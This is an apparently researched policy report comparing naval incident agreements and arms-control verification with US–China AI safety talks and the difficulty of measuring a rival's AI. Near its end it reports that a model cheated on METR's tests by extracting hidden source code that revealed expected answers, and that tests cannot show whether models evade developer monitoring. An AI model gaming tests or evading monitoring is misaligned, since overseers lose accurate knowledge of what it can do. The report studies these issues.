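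China's invitation to the RIMPAC naval exercise was controversial in Washington well before 2018. In April 2016, *Rescind China's invitation to join RIMPAC* (Kan, 2016) urged the Obama administration to withdraw it, and a congressman from Hawaii proposed to bar China by law, but the administration let China take part. The Trump administration withdrew the next invitation in May 2018, about a month before the exercise. The Pentagon said that China had put anti-ship missiles, air-defence missiles and electronic jammers on disputed islands in the South China Sea, and had landed a bomber on another island there. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called the decision unhelpful and compared the island bases to American bases in Hawaii and Guam.

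Asia Society's *Was China's RIMPAC Exclusion an Opening Salvo or a Wasted Shot?* predicted that the exclusion would have little effect on China's conduct, because taking part had always been more symbolic than useful. American law had kept China from learning much at RIMPAC, which protected American secrets but also left China with little to lose. China had no military reason to give up an island base to regain its invitation, even if Wang could call the withdrawal an insult.

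### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at dangerously close range, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers then needed only two short rounds of negotiation, in Moscow and Washington. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, thinks the talks went quickly because the officers stuck to practical matters and avoided political attention. The US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

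The agreement regulates how ships behave near each other and does not require either side to give up ships or weapons. A ship watching the other side's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and ships close to each other use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do. Crews may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides also give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies, and meet once a year to review the agreement. In 1973 they added a promise not to simulate attacks on each other's nonmilitary ships.

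The rules did not end harassment. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) reports that the Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days when the USS *Harlan County* was sent to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea in April 1980. They complained to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed before the end of the month. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May.

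A political quarrel nearly stopped even this agreement's meetings. But the Americans could count violations because both navies had accepted the same rules, and they knew whom to call about each violation.

The annual review also survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. American and Russian naval officers met in Moscow in June 2016 and in Washington in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The NATO–Russia Council fared much worse after the seizure.

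### The 1998 agreement with China

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It created regular meetings where the two defence ministries could discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it lacked the rules of conduct in the earlier US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War.

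The 1998 agreement had its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, and China held them for 11 days while diplomats negotiated. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The agreement had no rule about safe distances that they could use to judge who was at fault, and it played no real part in ending the standoff.

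In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling the maritime meetings and other military talks, and the maritime meetings did not resume until 2024. China closed this channel for preventing accidents when it was sending more ships and aircraft around Taiwan and accidents were more likely.

The channel has since shown some resilience. In November 2024 China's defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart because of US arms sales to Taiwan, but Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* notes that the maritime meeting went ahead as planned. The two armed forces may now value the talks more, or an arms sale may anger Beijing less than Pelosi's visit did.

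### Why did the Soviet agreement work better?

Most specialists rate the 1972 US-Soviet agreement above the 1998 US-China one. An obvious reason is that the 1972 agreement gave captains rules to follow, while the 1998 agreement set up meetings between officers. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) calls the first 16 years of those meetings relatively fruitless. In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and promised to review incidents every year under the 1998 agreement.

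Better rules might not have helped much in 2001, because China and the United States also disagreed about whether American surveillance ships and planes had a right to operate near China's coast. The Soviet Union had a large ocean-going navy and, like the United States, wanted freedom to sail near other countries' coasts. China wanted the American ships and planes to stay away altogether. A rule about safe distances is of limited use to a government with that aim, because making each visit risky is one way to discourage further visits.

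Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, concludes from this that the United States was right to refuse China an agreement like the Soviet one. UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* sets out his other arguments. Much of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese law-enforcement vessels and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover. He also thought China's navy did not deserve the same status as the Soviet navy, because it could not operate around the world. That argument is much weaker now that China's navy has more ships than America's and regularly sails far from home. The argument about non-naval vessels is stronger, although the two governments could write an agreement that covered them.

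Mutual exposure also mattered. Soviet and American ships followed each other, so a captain who harassed the other side could expect the same treatment. Most of the dangerous encounters between the United States and China have taken place near China, where American crews are the ones at risk. This may be changing as China's navy sails farther, and Chinese captains may come to want the protection of rules.

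Compliance with the Soviet agreement was also easy to verify, an advantage that an AI incident channel will lack. When one ship cuts across another's path, both crews see it and can usually photograph it. Almost every violation would be detected without inspectors, and neither navy had to reveal a secret to prove it was keeping the rules.

Nobody knows how many collisions the 1972 agreement prevented. The two navies signed it when both were worried about accidents and their governments were getting on better, so they might have become more careful anyway. The comparison with China has a similar weakness. China was less cooperative and its agreement had fewer rules, so either could explain the different results.

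The table compares the arrangements, with the export groups and the incident agreements each divided in two.

| Arrangement | What the rival was offered | What it could see | Penalty for bad conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the MTCR's rules from outside | Relief from US sanctions and the prospect of satellite launches | The published rules | US sanctions, often late and often waived | China's government apparently stopped exporting complete missiles, but Chinese companies still sell parts and technology |
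| Membership of the NSG | A full seat in a group that works by consensus | Whatever members share | Criticism from other members | China kept building reactors in Pakistan under a disputed exemption |
| RIMPAC | A place in the non-combat parts of the exercise | Little, because of US law | Loss of the invitation | China kept up its surveillance and armed the disputed islands, and the United States withdrew the invitation |
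| 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement | Shared rules, a direct naval channel and a yearly review | The other side's conduct at sea | Formal complaints, and the risk of similar treatment | Violations continued, but the two navies were still holding reviews in 2019 |
| 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular meetings, with rules for encounters added in 2014 | Whatever each side chose to discuss | None in the agreement, though either side could stop meeting | It did little in the 2001 crisis, and China suspended the meetings from 2022 to 2024 |

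## Which AI safety arrangements include China today?

No intergovernmental body that tests frontier AI includes both the United States and China. China is not a member of the Network, and the United States does not belong to WAICO. Some of their scientists meet privately, and the two governments have begun to talk directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel, but they have published very little about how it will work.

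### From Bletchley to the Network

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some British politicians objected, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release, but China did not join them.

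At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they would connect their work on AI safety science. China was again not among them, although one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and others.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, though individual Chinese experts have joined some meetings. China's lack of an AI safety institute in 2024 can't fully explain its absence, because Kenya didn't have one either. The members were mostly American allies, and the United States chaired the group.

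China can still learn from the members' joint tests while staying outside. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in setup changed the scores. Anyone can read the findings and download the model. But outsiders have no say in which tests the members adopt, and this could matter a lot if those tests later become the standard for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

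In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Two of them had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States' became CAISI that June. The Network's new name describes the narrower job of working out how to measure what AI systems can do. Britain took over as coordinator.

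In theory, a measurement group should find it easier to work with China than a safety policy group would, because its members wouldn't have to agree with Beijing about what governments should do with the results. But measuring a model's hacking ability also reveals how useful it would be in an attack. And the members don't need China's permission to study its open-weight models, as AISI and CAISI showed when they tested Kimi K3.

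### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, a coalition rather than a government agency, in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under China's industry ministry. Two of its best-known figures are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

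CnAISDA can host foreign researchers, send people to international meetings and present Chinese work on AI safety. Some of its members test models, so its representatives can discuss technical questions in depth with their foreign counterparts. It has no known power to make a Chinese developer hand over a model or delay a release.

Like CnAISDA, the British and American institutes mostly lack the power to hold up a release. They depend on voluntary agreements with companies, but they have their own technical staff and have examined several leading models before release. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has similar access. In China, the power to hold up a release lies mainly with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. Much of that assessment concerns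 political and other forbidden content.

This division of labour probably explains why CnAISDA focuses on dealing with other countries. By early 2025, several other governments had safety institutes that wanted a Chinese body to talk to. Inside China, ministries and state laboratories already had their own roles in AI policy, and a new national institute would have taken work from some of them. A coalition gave foreigners a body to contact without forcing Beijing to decide which of its institutions should be in charge.

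If the Network admitted CnAISDA as an observer, the Network's members would have regular contact with some of China's most informed researchers, but the Chinese government would not be committed to anything. Fu and Yao are well connected, so what they learned might reach China's leaders.

### WAICO

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, according to Gokce (2026), in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement also commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter.

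The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of governance proposals that Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South, the poorer countries that mostly use AI systems developed elsewhere.

WAICO has grown since then, though it may not be doing much yet. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a blogger's account of a Chinese foreign ministry briefing, Mchunu (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement by early November and that the organisation now has 38 founding members. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would work to get it physically running, focusing on practical cooperation and helping developing countries build their own abilities.

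The United States did not sign. Guo said that more countries were welcome, so Washington could presumably ask to join, but a general welcome is much less than an offer of a particular role to a rival. President Trump is unlikely to ask, since he said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

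One of the Network's ten founding members, Kenya, seems to belong to both bodies. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Kenya in its full list of the 29 signatories. Supercar Blondie is a car and technology site, so the list deserves some caution, but it has the right number of names and includes all six countries that Xinhua mentions. Singapore, which is close to both powers and active in AI safety, isn't on the list.

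Kenya's position shows that a government can join both bodies. Kenya could tell each group what the other is doing, where confidentiality rules allow it. But Kenya doesn't develop frontier AI. Among the 29 signatories, only China has models close to the best American ones, so a promise made inside WAICO could restrain at most one of the two main competitors. WAICO's members might get cheaper technology and training, which is a good reason to join but gives the United States no assurance about Chinese laboratories.

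China and the United States also both have seats at the United Nations, which China wants to be the main channel for AI governance. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that Guo took this position in September, when a journalist asked whether the new bilateral talks meant that China had accepted the narrower American view of AI governance. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through government dialogue. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue in August 2025, but the Trump administration rejects any attempt by international bodies to govern AI.

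### Where the scientists meet

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Yao has taken part, as have Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on a list of "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year, in Venice, they called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. They met in Shanghai in July 2025.

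The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including researchers from Chinese and American institutions. They sorted the open technical problems into three groups: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after release. They also looked for topics on which competitors would gain by working together, as rival aircraft makers do when they share information about crashes.

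China was also one of 30 countries, including the United States, that named an adviser to the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which a team led by Bengio published in January 2025.

These expert dialogues have mainly shown that specialists in both countries worry about many of the same dangers, and they have produced language that officials can borrow. It is much harder to show that the dialogues have changed a government's decisions.

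### Direct talks, 2024 to May 2026

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to it in California six months earlier. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese team. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

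On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises of their own, and American officials had been urging China to do the same.

The Lima statement didn't require either country to change any publicly known practice, so Downs and his colleagues would call it shallow. Neither country had said it wanted to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon, and neither can inspect the other's command system to make sure it doesn't. Still, the statement is short and specific, and both presidents endorsed the same idea in writing, which they have not done for anything agreed on military AI since.

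Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and planned two intergovernmental boards, one for trade and one for investment, which began operating in September. The next official talks on AI grew out of this economic relationship rather than the Geneva meeting.

### The September agreement

In September 2026, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, American and Chinese officials held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry announced it on 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The ministry was presumably counting only talks under the trade mechanism, since the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

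Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. The two men spend most of their time together on tariffs. This has an advantage, because the trade talks have been held often, while the Geneva talks were held once. But it also makes AI safety easier to trade for something else. Chinese officials once treated their missile promises as part of a wider bargain that included Taiwan, and either government could treat incident warnings the same way if the tariff talks went badly.

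After the state visit, each government published an account of what the presidents had agreed. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) quotes the American account, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Chinese account comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and, for the last row, from a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

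| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Their subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| The channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

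The two governments' accounts match on all practical points, which is good evidence that both accept the dialogue and the channel. They differ on terminology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like it too. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence".

The disagreement may be harmless, since Trump uses his term for AI in general. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, and there is no agreement that such a system exists. If the two governments ever write a binding text, they will have to decide which systems it covers, and lawyers could exploit the difference.

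Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the September results might be close to the most the current relationship allows. VOA reports that he sees any deeper cooperation as difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

### The events of November

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be the most substantial cooperation yet, because it would involve the people who test the models. For now the exchange is an American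 hope, since Xinhua and Global Times don't mention it in their accounts of the September and November meetings.

The idea has some support outside government. In a 2026 opinion piece in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times (2026), but Xi met Trump as planned. China had broken off maritime talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It may have kept this meeting because it also wanted lower tariffs, or because a chip rule is a smaller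 provocation.

The presidents met on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Global Times' report of that account does not mention military decisions.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers the interview, in which he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

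Bessent's account of what the presidents said to each other may well be right. It is consistent with Xi's public remark about human control, and China accepted a narrower version of the commitment, for nuclear weapons, in 2024. But neither country's generals could look up what their president had promised, and if the two governments later disagreed, each could describe the conversation differently.

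Trump also told reporters that day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which was a surprise because he had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The two governments had promised a round of AI talks for November, and the presidents' meeting did not replace it. UDN reports that the governments had confirmed 27 November as the date, and Caixin's 24 November article still describes the talks as forthcoming. By 28 November it was unclear whether the talks had taken place, and neither government appeared to have published any terms. Officials sometimes take several days to describe such meetings, so their silence is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

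### What the two governments have left open

Both governments have confirmed in writing that they will hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, and that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The only evidence for the exchange on testing and the agreement on military decisions is Bessent's word, and the only evidence for the joint guardrails is Trump's.

Even the confirmed incident channel is mostly undefined. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would tell the other. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no start date. The governments also haven't named the offices that would send and receive warnings. Technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need its own technical staff,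 who could work inside the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. CnAISDA would be an awkward choice for the Chinese side because companies have no known duty to report accidents to it.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers attacks as well as accidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes incidents in which an AI system behaves unexpectedly during research from those in which someone deliberately uses one to do harm. A government might report accidents at its own companies. It would be unlikely to announce an attack it had ordered, but the victim might still want to use the channel to ask who was responsible.

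The military understanding is vaguer still. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Bessent described it first as humans taking part in "any military decisions", then as AI not being autonomous for "major military actions", and later as no major operation starting without a human.

Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones to attack an airfield, and the drones then choose their own targets. This would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break the first, because no human helped decide what to hit. The first version would also rule out some weapons that navies already use, which neither government is likely to have intended. These include guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles when there is no time to ask a sailor.

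Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, sees a related problem even where a human has the final say. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could simply accept its recommendations. A rule requiring a human to be "involved" would not prevent this unless it also gave that person enough time and information to refuse.

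Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put some of this in writing there, but they also have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce.

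## Why is it hard to know how capable a rival's AI is?

If Trump and Xi agree to a written guardrail, each will want to know whether the other is keeping to it. To check, their officials would have to find out what the rival's laboratories can already do and what they are building next, and neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect its work. Rivals have had the same problem with weapons for a century, and political scientists have studied why they so seldom solve it.

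### Why do rivals so rarely agree to limit weapons?

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its economic output. In principle, two rivals could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they hardly ever do. Fear of secret cheating isn't enough to explain it, because a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, so inspection must have drawbacks of its own.

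Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with a deal. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, in which a deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state can use what it learns to win a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, there will be no deal, even when both states would gain from one.

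How much monitoring a deal needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that cheats has a probability λ of acquiring a new weapon in a given period. Trying costs it k, and the weapon is worth G. Its rival rewards restraint with concessions worth S, and withdraws them if it detects the cheating, with probability d, or if the finished weapon appears. The state has no reason to cheat if

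[λ + d(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret project has a 10 per cent chance of success, the rival needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the project's chance of success is 20 per cent, the rival needs about a 63 per cent chance of detecting it. If a state can safely allow only enough inspection for a 50 per cent chance of detection, it could make a deal about the slower weapon but not the faster one. AI is probably closer to the faster weapon, because developers release stronger models every few months.

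The model also implies that rivals with no secrets to protect could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make monitoring as thorough as they liked.

Coe and Vaynman use the trade-off to explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had some. A rival would similarly struggle to tell whether a government that refused to open an AI laboratory was hiding a breach or just protecting trade secrets.

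Governments can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspections for years before the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders gave way after they decided that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. The Americans had demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but found that they could not accept them themselves. Officials rely partly on judgement when they assess how severe the trade-off is, and they can revise that judgement.

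### How does AI compare with missiles and warships?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to try to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

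Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period. The table gives one or two examples of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships: agreements that each state checked with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, and space weapons since 1970: talks or proposals, but no agreement |

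Warships were the easiest to check. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and their heavy guns and armour set them apart from cargo ships. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore needed no inspectors. The same governments failed to limit their air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspectors might have solved that problem, but Britain did not want them to discover how few weapons it had stockpiled.

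Long-range missiles became easier to check over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change made the agreements of the 1970s possible. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation implies that AI would become easier to limit if military systems came to look different from civilian ones. There is little sign of that yet, since armed forces often adapt models that companies built for general use.

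Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone". The same model can find a flaw in a program for an engineer who wants to fix it or a hacker who wants to exploit it, and switching between the two may take no more than a new instruction. Similarly, a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The superpowers argued over this in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle.

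AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in a data centre might learn about banks, hospitals and weapons as well as the model being inspected. Nuclear technology differs mainly in having few uses, though its civilian and military uses are just as hard to separate. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear trade secrets, but they did not mention any risk to the rest of their country's defences.

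An agreement on AI may be less hopeless than this placement suggests. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that only improve other weapons from their data, and they describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they studied. AI also depends on hardware. A trained model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, but companies train it on expensive chips kept in large buildings. And inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian AI if an agreement covered every very large training run, whatever its purpose. That would mean giving up some civilian benefits, which neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to do.

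Factors other than technology also affect whether rivals agree. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible, sometimes with intensive verification and sometimes with very little.

Inspections would pose different risks to the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be safer for a country where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That describes the United States better than China, whose government is much more secretive. But American companies are ahead, so their laboratories have the technical secrets most worth stealing. American officials would mainly worry about losing that lead, while Chinese officials would also worry about what foreigners learned about their country's military and politics.

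### Models that outsiders have not seen

Outsiders mostly learn how capable a laboratory's AI is when it releases a model. In the first half of 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, and Axios reported that the release had reset the race overnight. Moonshot must have known for some time what its model could do, so the estimates were out of date before anyone in Washington could tell.

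The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September, after several American companies had released newer models. Some of those models were probably already far along in development in July, so a published gap between two countries depends partly on when their companies release models.

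A laboratory can also keep a strong model for its own use. It might do so to find and fix safety problems, to save on computing costs, or to speed up its research without revealing its progress to competitors. A rival government that sees no new release can't tell whether the laboratory is stuck, being careful, or pulling ahead in private.

Even a friendly evaluator depends on what the developer chooses to show. METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and information about internal incidents. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR still said that tests before release could not show whether a future model had learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because finding out would require deep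 access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI is unlikely to give Chinese officials that access if it hesitates to give it to a testing group in its own country.

### Methods that leave no trace

A government may not know that its rival has a better method for training AI models until a model built with it appears. The method may be only a few pages of mathematics. Researchers take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, and laboratories in both countries read each other's published papers. Satellites can't photograph any of this the way they can photograph the shipyard a state needs to copy a rival's warship.

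Copying a model's outputs, known as distillation, is a third route. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US security agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories dispute such claims.

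Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of another's, makes capability harder to estimate. The company may need less compute than its results suggest, so estimates based on its chips will be too low. Distillation may also copy common skills better than rare ones, in which case performance on everyday tasks will make the model look more capable than it is. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusation that Moonshot used distillation. They are weak evidence, because a company that had copied nothing might also have put less effort into hacking than into ordinary programming.

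Distillation also makes a lead unstable. If the stronger defences Anthropic described in October work, Chinese models could fall further behind even if their developers were just as skilled as before.

### The same model can get very different scores

Two teams can test the same model and reach very different results. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of an OpenAI model from September 2026 in two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed for the model.

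| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The best score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. This was predictable, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

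Both of Astra's headline scores are correct. One comes from the standard harness, which compares models on equal terms, and the other measures what the model can do with its developer's help. A government that tests a rival's model from outside will probably use something like the standard harness and underestimate what the developer can get the model to do.

It is also easy to confuse a model's capability with the effect of its harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely reported comparison, which TNW had also printed, between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. The comparison was faulty because Sol's score came from the standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Astra's score was therefore about eight times Sol's, but readers of the headline would have thought it was nearly thirteen times as high.

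METR had a different problem measuring Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

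| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

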